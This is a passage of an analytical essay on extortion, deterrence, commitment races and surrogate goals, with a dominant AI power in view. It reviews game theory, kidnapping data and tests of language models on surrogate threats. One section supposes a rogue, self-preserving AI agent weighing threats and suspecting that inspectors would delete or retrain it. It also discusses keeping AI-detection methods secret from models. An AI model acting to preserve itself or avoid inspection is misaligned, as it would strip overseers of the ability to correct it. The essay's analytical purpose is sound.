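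But even such a group may depend on financiers, suppliers and state sponsors who are less committed. These helpers are easiest to deter early on, when success is still unlikely. Suppose a supplier values a successful attack at 1,000 and regards punishment for helping as a loss of 500. If the plot has a 5% chance of success when he joins, helping is worth 50 to him, so a 15% chance of punishment (an expected loss of 75) is enough to deter him. If the chance of success has risen to 80% by the time he is asked to help, helping is worth 800 to him, and even certain punishment won't deter him.

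A lone attacker may not need such helpers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is more likely to spread weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups than to overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers. If AI does the work of a chemist or a programmer, it removes an accomplice whom the dominant power could have frightened or bribed, though the attacker might still have to buy equipment from somebody. Once he makes a demand, the dominant power can at least talk to him, and he may be easier to buy off than an organisation because he has no faction to persuade.

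Deterring such people could require harsh methods. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* (Fisher, 2007) argues that the policies needed to deter terrorists would conflict directly with core American values. An uncontrolled AI might be willing to use such policies, but its ruthlessness would give a weaker actor less reason to believe that the AI would spare it if it complied.

### What a rogue AI agent could lose

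*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that deterrence might not make sense against a rogue AI. Deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. On this view, a highly capable, uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives or make decisions that way, so a threat of retaliation couldn't coerce it.

But the paper also describes this AI as "self-preserving", and an agent that tries to preserve itself has a reason to avoid destruction. Even an agent that doesn't care about its own survival has something to lose if it has a goal. If it wants to prove theorems, for instance, it would prove fewer of them if it lost its computers. Planning an effective attack also involves weighing possible losses against gains and predicting how people will respond, so an agent that plans attacks well should be able to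 understand a threat.

This reply only shows that deterrence is possible in principle. The agent might care so much about a goal the dominant power can't accept that no penalty would deter it. Or it might have no stable goal, like the ransomware agent that failed to keep the key its victim would have needed. And if the agent has copies, the dominant power may not know whether it is dealing with all of them. Both sides' arguments are theoretical, since nobody has yet had to deter a powerful rogue AI.

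Offers might work better than threats on an agent with modest goals, such as the theorem-prover. The dominant power could offer it a fixed amount of computing time if it stayed where inspectors could watch it. But the agent would have good reason to suspect a trap, because inspectors who can watch it can also delete or retrain it. The dominant power might reassure it with a public record of keeping such deals with other AI systems.

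A policy to deter rogue agents would have to be public for them to know about it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that developers already train models on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, and compares this to giving an enemy one's war plans. A dominant power could publish the penalties and rewards but keep its detection methods secret.

### Why strength gets in the way of a deal

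The dominant power needs weaker actors to believe its promises whenever it asks them to disarm, stop hiding weapons or drop a demand. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that even strong states have succeeded in only about a third of their attempts at coercion.

Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* argues that a weak state may resist a strong challenger because yielding invites more demands. A strong challenger is more likely to underestimate how much yielding would damage the weak state's reputation, and so to offer too little compensation. A weak state might therefore fight a war it expects to lose, even if it is certain the challenger will carry out its threat.

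Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro offer a simpler explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. The target may resist because it thinks the challenger will keep demanding more even if it gives in, rather than because it hopes to improve its reputation. This affects what the dominant power should offer. If the small country is worried about its reputation, some uranium or a face-saving agreement might be enough. If it expects to be attacked whatever it does, it needs a reason to believe that the attack won't come.

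Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN inspectors that his country had no guarantee against attack whether or not it met their demands. Making a threat to punish more believable makes a promise not to punish less believable, which Pauly calls the "assurance dilemma". He studies efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

Cebul and colleagues tested part of this in a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about a hypothetical crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others that the United States was. The survey also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

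Respondents who read that China was stronger rated its threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale. They rated its promise to leave American forces alone if the United States gave in about 0.2 points less credible. A record of keeping its deal with Vietnam raised confidence in that promise by about a third of a point and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, but had no clear effect on belief in the threat.

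Greater power still helped China overall, because respondents became less willing to resist. However, the typical respondent thought China only about as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for greater power to make the threat more believable. A small state may already be certain that a dominant AI power can carry out its threats. More power would then make those threats little more believable, and could still make the dominant power's promises less believable. Most respondents weren't policymakers, and none had to worry about their country's survival, so the survey is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

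A reputation for restraint therefore seems especially valuable to a dominant power, and it should start building one early. Cebul and colleagues describe how Bismarck took no territory from Austria after defeating it and signed treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. This delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades, until his successors abandoned his approach. Many governments today will give more weight to what happened to Libya after it disarmed than to any statement of good intentions.

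### When leverage is about to run out

Promises are hardest to believe when the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose the small country's missiles still work this year, but the dominant power's interceptors will make them useless next year. The small country could delay the interceptors for many years by attacking the factory that makes them, but it expects to lose 300 in the retaliation. If it waits and the dominant power overruns it next year, it will lose 1,000.

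The dominant power would lose 2,000 if the small country attacked the factory and would gain only 200 by overrunning the small country, so today it would promise to leave the small country alone. But next year the factory will no longer be in danger, and the dominant power could still gain 200 by breaking its promise. If both governments know this, the small country should attack now, although both would be better off if the dominant power could commit to keeping its promise.

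Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon and Powell developed the idea to explain why states sometimes fight even when each knows the other's strength and intentions. Better intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because the small country already foresees correctly that the dominant power will have no reason to keep its word.

Money helps only if it arrives before the shift. The small country would save 700 by attacking. To buy it off, the dominant power would have to pay more than 700 at once, in a form it couldn't take back when it invaded. Offering 100 a year for ten years would cost the dominant power half as much as losing the factory, but it wouldn't be enough, because the small country can safely count on only the first payment.

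In practice, the small country would be uncertain whether the dominant power will invade. If it thinks the chance of an invasion is 40%, waiting has an expected loss of 400, and it should still attack. If it thinks the chance is 25%, the expected loss is 250, and it should wait. The dominant power only has to convince the small country that the chance is below 30%.

### How a dominant power could tie its own hands

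Patell and Guest examine how the United States could lower that chance if it gained an overwhelming lead in AI. Most of their proposals would apply to any dominant power run by people. An effective proposal has to change what the dominant power will want to do, or be able to do, once it is much stronger.

Spending money to signal good intentions does not prove them. Suppose the dominant power scraps weapons worth 150 to show that it is peaceful. One that secretly planned to invade would do the same, because scrapping them would protect its factory and it would still gain 200 the following year. An aggressive government has even more to gain from looking peaceful than a peaceful one does.

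Penalizing a broken promise works better, but in this example the penalty has to be at least 200. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment would be enough. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if their own country benefited, and other governments might no longer be able to retaliate.

A deposit could provide a larger penalty. The dominant power could place assets worth 250 with a third party and lose them if it invaded. But if it had a 30% chance of seizing the assets back, the deposit would have to be at least 286. The deposit would also have to stay in place, because if the assets were returned on a fixed date, the dominant power could invade the next day.

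Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as a deposit. The dominant power could keep a large number in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after an invasion. The deposit might have to grow over time, because one that looks large today might mean little to an economy that AI had made many times richer. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts, which wouldn't become more abundant.

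Another option is to build weapons that can't start a war, such as "active shields" that would fire only after an enemy attacked. Other countries would have to verify that the restriction was real, that it covered enough of the arsenal and that nobody could fool the sensors. A missile that switches off when it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to track its own location.

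Neither would fully reassure a small country that relies on nuclear retaliation. Although interceptors can't be used to invade, they can stop the missiles that the country relies on to deter an invasion. To reassure it, the dominant power might also have to limit its own defences, which would leave the dominant power open to extortion.

The dominant power could also set its military data centres to shut down automatically if it launched a first strike. Patell and Guest point out that an enemy might fake the evidence of a strike. An extorter that learned how to do this would gain a serious new threat, so the shutdown mechanism could do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

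A government could instead train its AI systems to refuse orders that would destroy another country. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to be sure that there were no secret models without the restriction. The restriction would also have to carry over to any successors those systems helped to build.

Ordinary laws can help a little, if legislators write them with AI in mind. An American bill from 2014 would have required consultation with Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined partly as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. That definition might not have covered an attack in which AI-controlled weapons disarmed a small country within hours, without soldiers.

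Patell and Guest think several weak measures together might be enough if rivals are unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or use it against them. A rival that expects to catch up also needs protection for only a few years. A small country with no AI industry can't expect to catch up, so it needs promises that last much longer.

An uncontrolled AI might be able to make firmer commitments than a government could, for example by altering its own goals and letting others inspect the result. But a weaker actor might not understand what it was inspecting.

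Any reliable way of making promises could also attract extorters. Patell and Guest worry that adversaries could coerce the United States into commitments it shouldn't make, and they recommend concentrating on mechanisms for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A missile that can't enter the small country's airspace would be fairly safe to offer, because it would do little for an extorter who wants 100,000 chips. A deposit is riskier because it can back many kinds of promises. The small country could, for example, threaten a launch unless the dominant power agreed to forfeit the deposit if it reimposed sanctions.

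## Committing never to yield

A dominant power that can make binding promises could also promise never to pay. If this refusal commitment works, it deters anyone from making a threat. Suppose the small country is certain that no threat will get it the 100,000 chips. If it threatens anyway, it must either back down with nothing or launch and be destroyed, so it is better off making no threat. The dominant power then loses nothing and never finds out whether the small country would have launched.

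For this to happen, the small country has to learn of the commitment before binding itself to a threat. It also has to believe that the dominant power would still refuse to yield with missiles pointed at its cities.

### A kidnapper and a family

*A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) analyses a target that can't commit itself to refusing. A kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and names a ransom. The family makes an offer, and the kidnapper releases or kills the hostage. The police may catch him either way.

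Killing the hostage never helps the kidnapper, because he gives up the ransom and risks a heavier punishment. If he were purely rational, the family could offer nothing and he would still release the hostage. Selten therefore assumes that a low offer may provoke him into killing the hostage against his own interest. The probability that he does so is a(1 − C/D), where C is the offer, D is the demand and a is the probability when the family offers nothing.

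Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out Selten's solution. The kidnapper should demand the largest sum that the family will pay in full, which is

D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − c)

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and c is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

Suppose W is 1,000, a is 25% and c, the chance of capture, is 20%. The kidnapper demands 250 and the family pays. If he demanded 333, the family would offer 125, and if he demanded more than 417, it would offer nothing. Better policing raises the kidnapper's best demand, because families pay more readily when they are likely to recover the money. If the chance of capture is 50%, his best demand rises to 400. But he still keeps 200 on average, and his expected punishment is larger, so kidnapping becomes less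 attractive.

If the family could bind itself in advance to offer nothing, the kidnapper would face a risk of punishment with no prospect of a ransom, so he wouldn't take a hostage. But if the family has only said it would refuse, it will change its mind once he has a hostage, because it loses 200 on average by paying and 250 by refusing.

Iqbal and colleagues also let the chance of capture depend on what the kidnapper does. If the police are more likely to catch him after a release than after a killing, releasing the hostage may no longer be his best choice. The same problem could arise when an extorter demands chips, because collecting them may reveal its location. A dominant power that planned to pay and then hunt the extorter down would weaken the extorter's reason not to carry out its threat.

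### When governments keep the pledge

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, ask when a government would want to commit itself to not negotiating. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that a hostage-taking fails. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. According to Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, the pledge reliably stops hostage-taking only if:

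- the terrorists believe it;
- the government knows in advance what refusing could cost it;
- the terrorists gain only if they win concessions;
- the government spends enough on protection to make attacks fail.

Sandler and Arce doubt all four. The third fails for groups that want publicity or martyrdom rather than payment. The second fails because a government makes its pledge before it knows whom the terrorists will seize. If the hostages are valuable enough, keeping the pledge is worse for the government than breaking it. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because a government that had good reason to adopt it later has good reason to abandon it.

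Israel had a policy of not negotiating, but in May 1974 it was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot. President Reagan declared in 1985, according to War on the Rocks, that America would never make concessions to terrorists, but his administration traded arms for three hostages that year and the next.

One remedy is to make giving in worse for the target, for example through a constitutional amendment or a penalty for whoever agrees to the demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a public announcement can have the same effect, because the target loses credibility if it then gives in. But a large enough threat can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose a target faces a demand for 100 and would lose another 1,000 by breaking its pledge. If the threatened harm is 10,000, the earlier inequality for a single threat implies that the target would refuse unless it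 thought the chance of a launch was above 11%. If the extorter threatened ten times as much harm, that threshold would fall to 1.1%. Extorters choose what to threaten, so a pledge like this could push the most determined ones towards bigger threats.

The dominant power could remove the limit by giving the decision to an AI system that nobody can overrule. That system would also refuse when the people who installed it desperately wanted to yield.

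### What hostage-takers did

Most of the evidence on refusal comes from kidnappings. The American policy of refusing concessions began in March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian hours after news of his remarks reached the Middle East. Jenkins explains in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (RAND Corporation, 2018) that Nixon's answer to one question became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

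The best evidence for the policy is a 2016 analysis by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler. They compared kidnappings of American and British citizens with kidnappings of people from the European Union and from countries known to make concessions. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' success in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler calls giving in "trading one for one", because each release leads to roughly one more abduction.

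None of these countries always refused. Jenkins reports that from 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases with American hostages and 23.8% of cases with hostages from the countries known for paying. Other governments may have made some of the concessions for Americans. A government that never paid might deter more kidnappers than these figures suggest.

Jenkins finds little historical evidence that the American policy deters anyone. In the database he uses, kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. From 1970 to 2016 they took 356 Americans in total, more than from any other country he compares. Britain, which also refuses to pay, came second with 149, ahead of France with 143 and Germany with 108.

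New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined at least 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 and also found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. The policy seemed to matter after capture. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), compared with 25% of the Americans and 33% of the British. Jenkins cautions that intense hostility to the United States probably explains part of this difference.

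These findings conflict less than they seem to. How many of a country's citizens are kidnapped depends heavily on how many work in dangerous places, so Americans could be kidnapped most often even if the policy deterred many kidnappers. Sandler himself says that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does. Brandt and his co-authors followed each group of countries over time, which partly avoids this problem, but Jenkins still thinks other circumstances may have affected their results.

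Jenkins sees stronger evidence that paying encourages kidnappers than that refusing deters them. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in September 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. A payment can also encourage other groups. According to War on the Rocks, after Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews from Algerian pirates in the 1790s, pirates from Tripoli demanded money too.

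Refusal can also divert extorters to someone else. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to corporations, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. If a dominant government refused to pay, extorters might target its companies or allies.

A coalition has the further problem that each member may want a separate peace. Sandler and Arce describe research on countries that let terrorists operate on their territory as long as the terrorists don't harm them. Each country does better by making such a deal, but the deals undo other countries' efforts against the terrorists. A member of a dominant coalition might likewise quietly pay to keep its own cities off the target list.

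Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does. Brazil gave in every time, but it followed each prisoner release with a massive crackdown, and the guerrillas eventually lost.

### Breaking even

Suppose a dominant power faces 10 threats a year. Each comes with a demand for 100 and a 5% chance that the extorter will do harm worth 10,000 if refused. Yielding every time costs 1,000 a year. Refusing every time would cost 5,000 a year if it deterred nobody, so its cost is

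5,000(1 − s)

where s is the share of threats that the policy prevents. Refusal is cheaper only if s is above 80%.

This assumes that yielding doesn't attract more threats. If it raises the number to 50 a year, the loss from yielding is also 5,000 a year, and the loss from refusing is smaller if refusing prevents any threats. Larger demands also increase the loss from yielding. If demands grew in the same proportion as the prisoner releases in Brazil, which rose from 15 to 70, the loss would be about 4,700 a year.

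| Situation | Yearly cost of yielding | Yearly cost of refusing if nobody is deterred | Share of threats refusal must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding attracts no extra threats | 1,000 | 5,000 | More than 80% |
| Demands grow as they did in Brazil | About 4,700 | 5,000 | More than 7% |
| Yielding raises threats to 50 a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | Any share above zero |
| Defences stop nine-tenths of the harm | 1,000 | 500 | None |

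When the demand stays at 100, refusing is better than yielding if it leads to fewer than a fifth as many threats. If concessions cause 87% more kidnappings, the largest effect Brandt and his co-authors found, refusing leaves 53% as many (1/1.87). That would be too little deterrence for a power facing these threats. A small state that would lose everything in a war may be easier to deter than a kidnapper, because it has less reason to gamble that the dominant power will break its word.

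Jenkins's reasons why a pledge might fail suggest how hard it is to deter 80% of extorters. Kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. Suppose 95% of potential extorters know of the dominant power's commitment, 90% of those believe it, and 90% of those want only the payment. The commitment then deters about 77% of potential extorters, just short of 80%.

A new policy may also need time to work. If refusal deters nobody for two years and then prevents 90% of threats, losses are 8,000 higher than under yielding over those two years and 500 a year lower afterwards. The dominant power would break even 18 years after adopting the policy. A public record of refusing smaller demands could make refusal start deterring threats sooner, as long as extorters expected the power to treat large demands the same way.

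A flexible policy can do better than an absolute one. Sandler and Arce summarise a 1993 model by Lapan and Sandler in which a government doesn't know how strong a terrorist group is and learns from its first attacks. The government prefers an outcome in which it gives in to groups whose attacks exceed a certain level, though it sometimes mistakes a weak group for a strong one and regrets giving in. This approach makes sense when the first attack is a bomb in a market, but a dominant power can't learn much from a first attack that is an epidemic.

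### When one execution is too many

In these averages, a carried-out threat is a large loss from which the dominant power can recover. That is wrong if a single carried-out threat would destroy the power or kill most of the people it protects. The size of the demands then hardly matters, and the dominant power should choose the policy under which a threat is least likely to be carried out.

Even a very successful commitment to refuse may not be safe enough. If it prevents 90% of the 10 threats a year, one threat a year remains, with a 5% chance of being carried out. The chance that no threat is carried out in 30 years is then only about 21%. If the commitment prevents 99% of threats, that chance rises to about 86%.

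Yielding isn't safe either. An extorter may launch by accident after getting what it demanded, or may never have meant to keep the deal. Suppose yielding brings 50 threats a year, each with a 0.1% chance of being carried out anyway. The yearly risk is again about 5%, so refusal is safer only if it prevents more than 90% of threats.

If a dominant power refused every demand except those backed by a threat of irreparable harm, extorters would know what capabilities to build. The exception would do less damage if only a few actors could ever make such a threat and the dominant power already knew who they were, but it would be reckless if many small groups could design a pathogen.

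### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Suppose the dominant power has a policy of refusing, but a believable threat arrives anyway. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should now pay.

A causal reasoner chooses the action with the best effects from now on. Refusing can't undo a threat that has already been made. It can discourage later extorters, but the causal reasoner already counts the loss of that benefit among the harms of giving in. If the expected harm from refusing is still larger, it gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a purely causal reasoner might also be a weak extorter. After a refusal, it would gain nothing by carrying out a threat that also harmed its own interests, so a target could perhaps ignore the threat.

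An updateless reasoner follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned of the threat. Suppose an extorter threatens only targets it thinks will pay, and it predicts a target's policy correctly 90% of the time. A target that would pay is threatened 90% of the time and pays 100 each time, so it loses 90 on average. A target that would refuse is threatened only the 10% of the time that the extorter misjudges it. Each threat carries an expected loss of 500, so this target loses 50 on average. The updateless reasoner therefore refuses, even though paying would save it an expected 400 once it has been threatened. If the extorter were right less than about 83% of the time, paying would be the better policy.

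The obvious objection to refusing is that the target accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe to uphold a policy that has just failed to deter a threat. But if the target is willing to make an exception at this point, it does give in to extortion, and an extorter good at predicting its behavior would have known that. Both points are correct, and the dispute is about whether to judge the single decision or the policy behind it.

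In practice, the two kinds of reasoner may often do the same thing. A causal reasoner that expects threats has good reason to bind itself to refuse, because doing so causes fewer threats. The difference matters most when the extorter predicts the target's response before the target can bind itself.

An updateless reasoner won't always refuse. If a fanatical group sends its demand to everyone regardless of how they will respond, a policy of refusing won't prevent the demand, and giving in may be better. Ordinary extorters therefore have a reason to pose as fanatics. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless target might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible. Extorters would then have no reason to produce such evidence, but the target would also ignore evidence that was accurate.

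The same kind of reasoning might restrain an extorter. An updateless agent could ask which policy it would have wanted before it knew whether it would be making threats or receiving them, and conclude that it should never extort anyone. This conclusion holds only if its decisions are strongly correlated with those of other agents. A dominant power would be unwise to count on such a correlation when facing a small group of people with a pathogen.

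### Racing to commit

An extorter can likewise commit to launching an attack unless it gets the chips. If it does so before the dominant power has committed to refusing, the dominant power has to choose between handing over the chips and risking the attack, so each side wants to commit first.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) calls this a "commitment race", a term from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and illustrates it with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless the other has just done the same.

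On these numbers, a driver who can't see the other car should throw out the wheel if there is less than a 10% chance that the other driver has already done so. That chance is lowest at the start, so both drivers have a reason to act then, before either has learned anything about the other. If both do, they crash, although each would have preferred to swerve had they known what the other was doing. Similarly, a dominant power might bind itself to refuse while an extorter was binding itself to launch, and neither could then stop the attack.

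Better monitoring could make this less likely. Clifton notes that a country watching another closely would probably notice it building a doomsday device. But monitoring also makes commitments more valuable, since there is less reason to make one that the other side can't see. Clifton leaves open which effect is larger. It probably depends on timing, because monitoring helps most if it reveals a commitment while the other side can still change its plans.

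Laws can also limit such commitments. Clifton notes that a threatener typically can't ask the courts to lock him up if he fails to carry out his threat. A dominant power could similarly try to ban automatic launch systems, though the states that have them would resist.

### Whether intelligence buys the first move

Greater intelligence should help the dominant power commit early. It could anticipate threats and announce its policy before the groups that might make them have formed. If its AI could do a year's analysis in a day, the power could examine a commitment thoroughly and still adopt it early. An uncontrolled AI would benefit most, because a government would still need time to debate the policy and pass laws.

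But intelligence doesn't make a commitment more binding. A simple timer can bind an extorter as firmly as an advanced AI can bind a government, and a vow made by fanatics may be nearly as firm. The dominant power's ability to predict a weaker actor can even help that actor, as it helped the small country's president in the earlier example. To avoid this, the dominant power has to be known to refuse no matter what it predicts. Its predictions then become much less useful for deciding whether to yield, though it can still use them to find and stop extorters.

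The weaker actor must also be able to check the commitment. The small country might accept that an AI had adopted a policy of refusal but suspect that the president could override it. Reagan's record would support that suspicion. Outsiders might be unable to understand a superintelligent system's code, so a small, separate program that controls all chip transfers might be more convincing than the system's own promise. The program would have to be simple enough for a rival's engineers to inspect, and it would cover only demands for chips.

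The dominant power is therefore most likely to be able to commit first against actors that can't yet threaten it. Existing nuclear states have had decades to make their own commitments. North Korea's 2022 promise of automatic retaliation, for example, came before any power had a dominant lead in AI. But that commitment is meant to deter an attack. Using the same missiles to demand chips would require a new commitment, and the dominant power could still announce its refusal first.

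## Making a carried-out threat less harmful

A commitment to refuse will sometimes fail to deter an extorter, which may then carry out its threat. Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage. The target comes to care about something whose loss would be harmless, and it responds to threats against that thing exactly as it would to threats against what it really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published it the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

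Baumann imagines someone whom an extorter threatens to kill unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extorter can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere rather than killing her. She picks such a specific goal because these spheres hardly ever occur otherwise, so the goal won't affect the rest of her life.

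People can't easily change what they care about, but they can give an AI agent a surrogate goal and let it bargain on their behalf. An updateless reasoner might not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of acting as if it had a surrogate goal.

### What each side gets

In the earlier example, Alice demanded $1,000 from Bob and had a button that would destroy his $10,000 but cost her $500 to press. Suppose Bob has an AI agent decide whether to pay, and tells it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money as a $10,000 loss. Alice can now threaten to burn the $500 instead of threatening to press the button.

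| | Alice threatens to press the button | Alice threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent pays | Alice +1,000, Bob −1,000 | Alice +1,000, Bob −1,000 |
| It refuses and Alice backs off | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| It refuses and Alice carries out the threat | Alice −500, Bob −10,000 | Alice −500, Bob 0 |

If the agent pays 60% of the time and Alice carries out half of the threats it refuses, she gains $500 on average with either threat. The surrogate goal lowers Bob's average loss from $2,600 to $600. The remaining loss is all ransom, which surrogate goals don't prevent.

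Alice has no reason yet to prefer the new threat. Bob could give her one by having his agent react just as strongly if she burns only $490, which would make switching worth $2 to her on average. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, which is to make the agent less willing to pay when she threatens the button. But if Alice overlooks the surrogate, she will be threatening the real button against an agent that is less willing to pay.

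### Safe Pareto improvements

If both sides bargain through delegates, they can jointly change their delegates' instructions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions would raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

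The governments could instead tell their commissions to make their demands without raising an army, and to treat a clash between those demands as if it were the war.

| Aliceland, Bobbesia | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | What the countries really get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Demand, yield | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Yield, demand | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
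| Yield, yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. If those decisions would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, nothing changes. Each government has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

To state the definition, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ a version in which the delegates choose from some or all of the same actions, perhaps with different payoffs. Π(Γ) is the outcome the delegates reach when they play Γ, and u is what an outcome is really worth to each of the original players. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every player,

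u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Because this is certain, the governments don't need to agree on how likely a war was. That helps when each government expects the other to back down, since neither would then consider an even split an improvement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's results about which games have safe Pareto improvements rest on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an action if another would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change what they choose. The second is that delegates play two games the same way if, once those actions are removed, the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that players can adopt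 any safe Pareto improvement through conditional instructions that no player would gain by abandoning, provided the original game would have given each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to.

The assumption about similar games seems more doubtful. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the context of a decision can matter. A commission that knows the "war" is only a quarrel between unarmed leaders might be bolder than one that expects casualties.

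Replacing a real war with a simulated one is a related idea, but it can easily shift bargaining power. Clifton describes two countries that let a trusted simulator decide who gets a territory, which spares both of them the fighting. A small country would almost always lose the simulation. Its only leverage was the damage a real war would do, and it would lose that leverage unless the dominant power kept bargaining as though the war would be real.

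### Whether each side would agree

An improvement that helps both sides can still fail if one side expects the other to take advantage of it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), where each agent commits to a program that can read the other's. Their solution is "renegotiation", in which programs whose demands clash fall back on an outcome that is better for both agents.

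The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but if the talks fail they fight for control without the device.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that, under certain conditions, each agent prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. For the dominant power in the running example, this would limit the loss from failed talks to 100 instead of 10,000. But their proof assumes that the agents commit independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. It also assumes that an agent doesn't expect others to opt out and then bargain harder against those who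 take part. The independence assumption is a serious limitation here because extorters and their targets often each try to commit before the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that unpublished work suggests the proof may not need this assumption.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let the players make payments. They generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes and found that payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common. In another scheme, the players agree never to fight, but if their moves would have led to a fight, each gives up as much as it would have lost. What they give up goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance, and the players share the sale price.

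This scheme destroys nothing, but in a nuclear standoff the small country would have to hand over nearly everything it has. The outsider would also profit if the talks failed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider can't influence the players, but this would be hard to guarantee if it were another government.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate version that would cost the threatener the same to carry out. In one, a dishonest company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money instead. They wanted the model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in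 to the ordinary one.

Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. The first has a model check whether the text contains a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as the ordinary one, and the third has it respond. The third prompt doesn't show that the original threat was harmless, so the model has no reason to take it less seriously. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios about money that might burn, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

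The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. A much more capable delegate might notice that someone had rewritten the threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target could also take countermeasures. At first, some models refused every threat and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before testing. No extorter took part, so the results are evidence that a target can follow a surrogate goal, but not that an extorter would threaten that goal.

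### Whether a surrogate invites more threats

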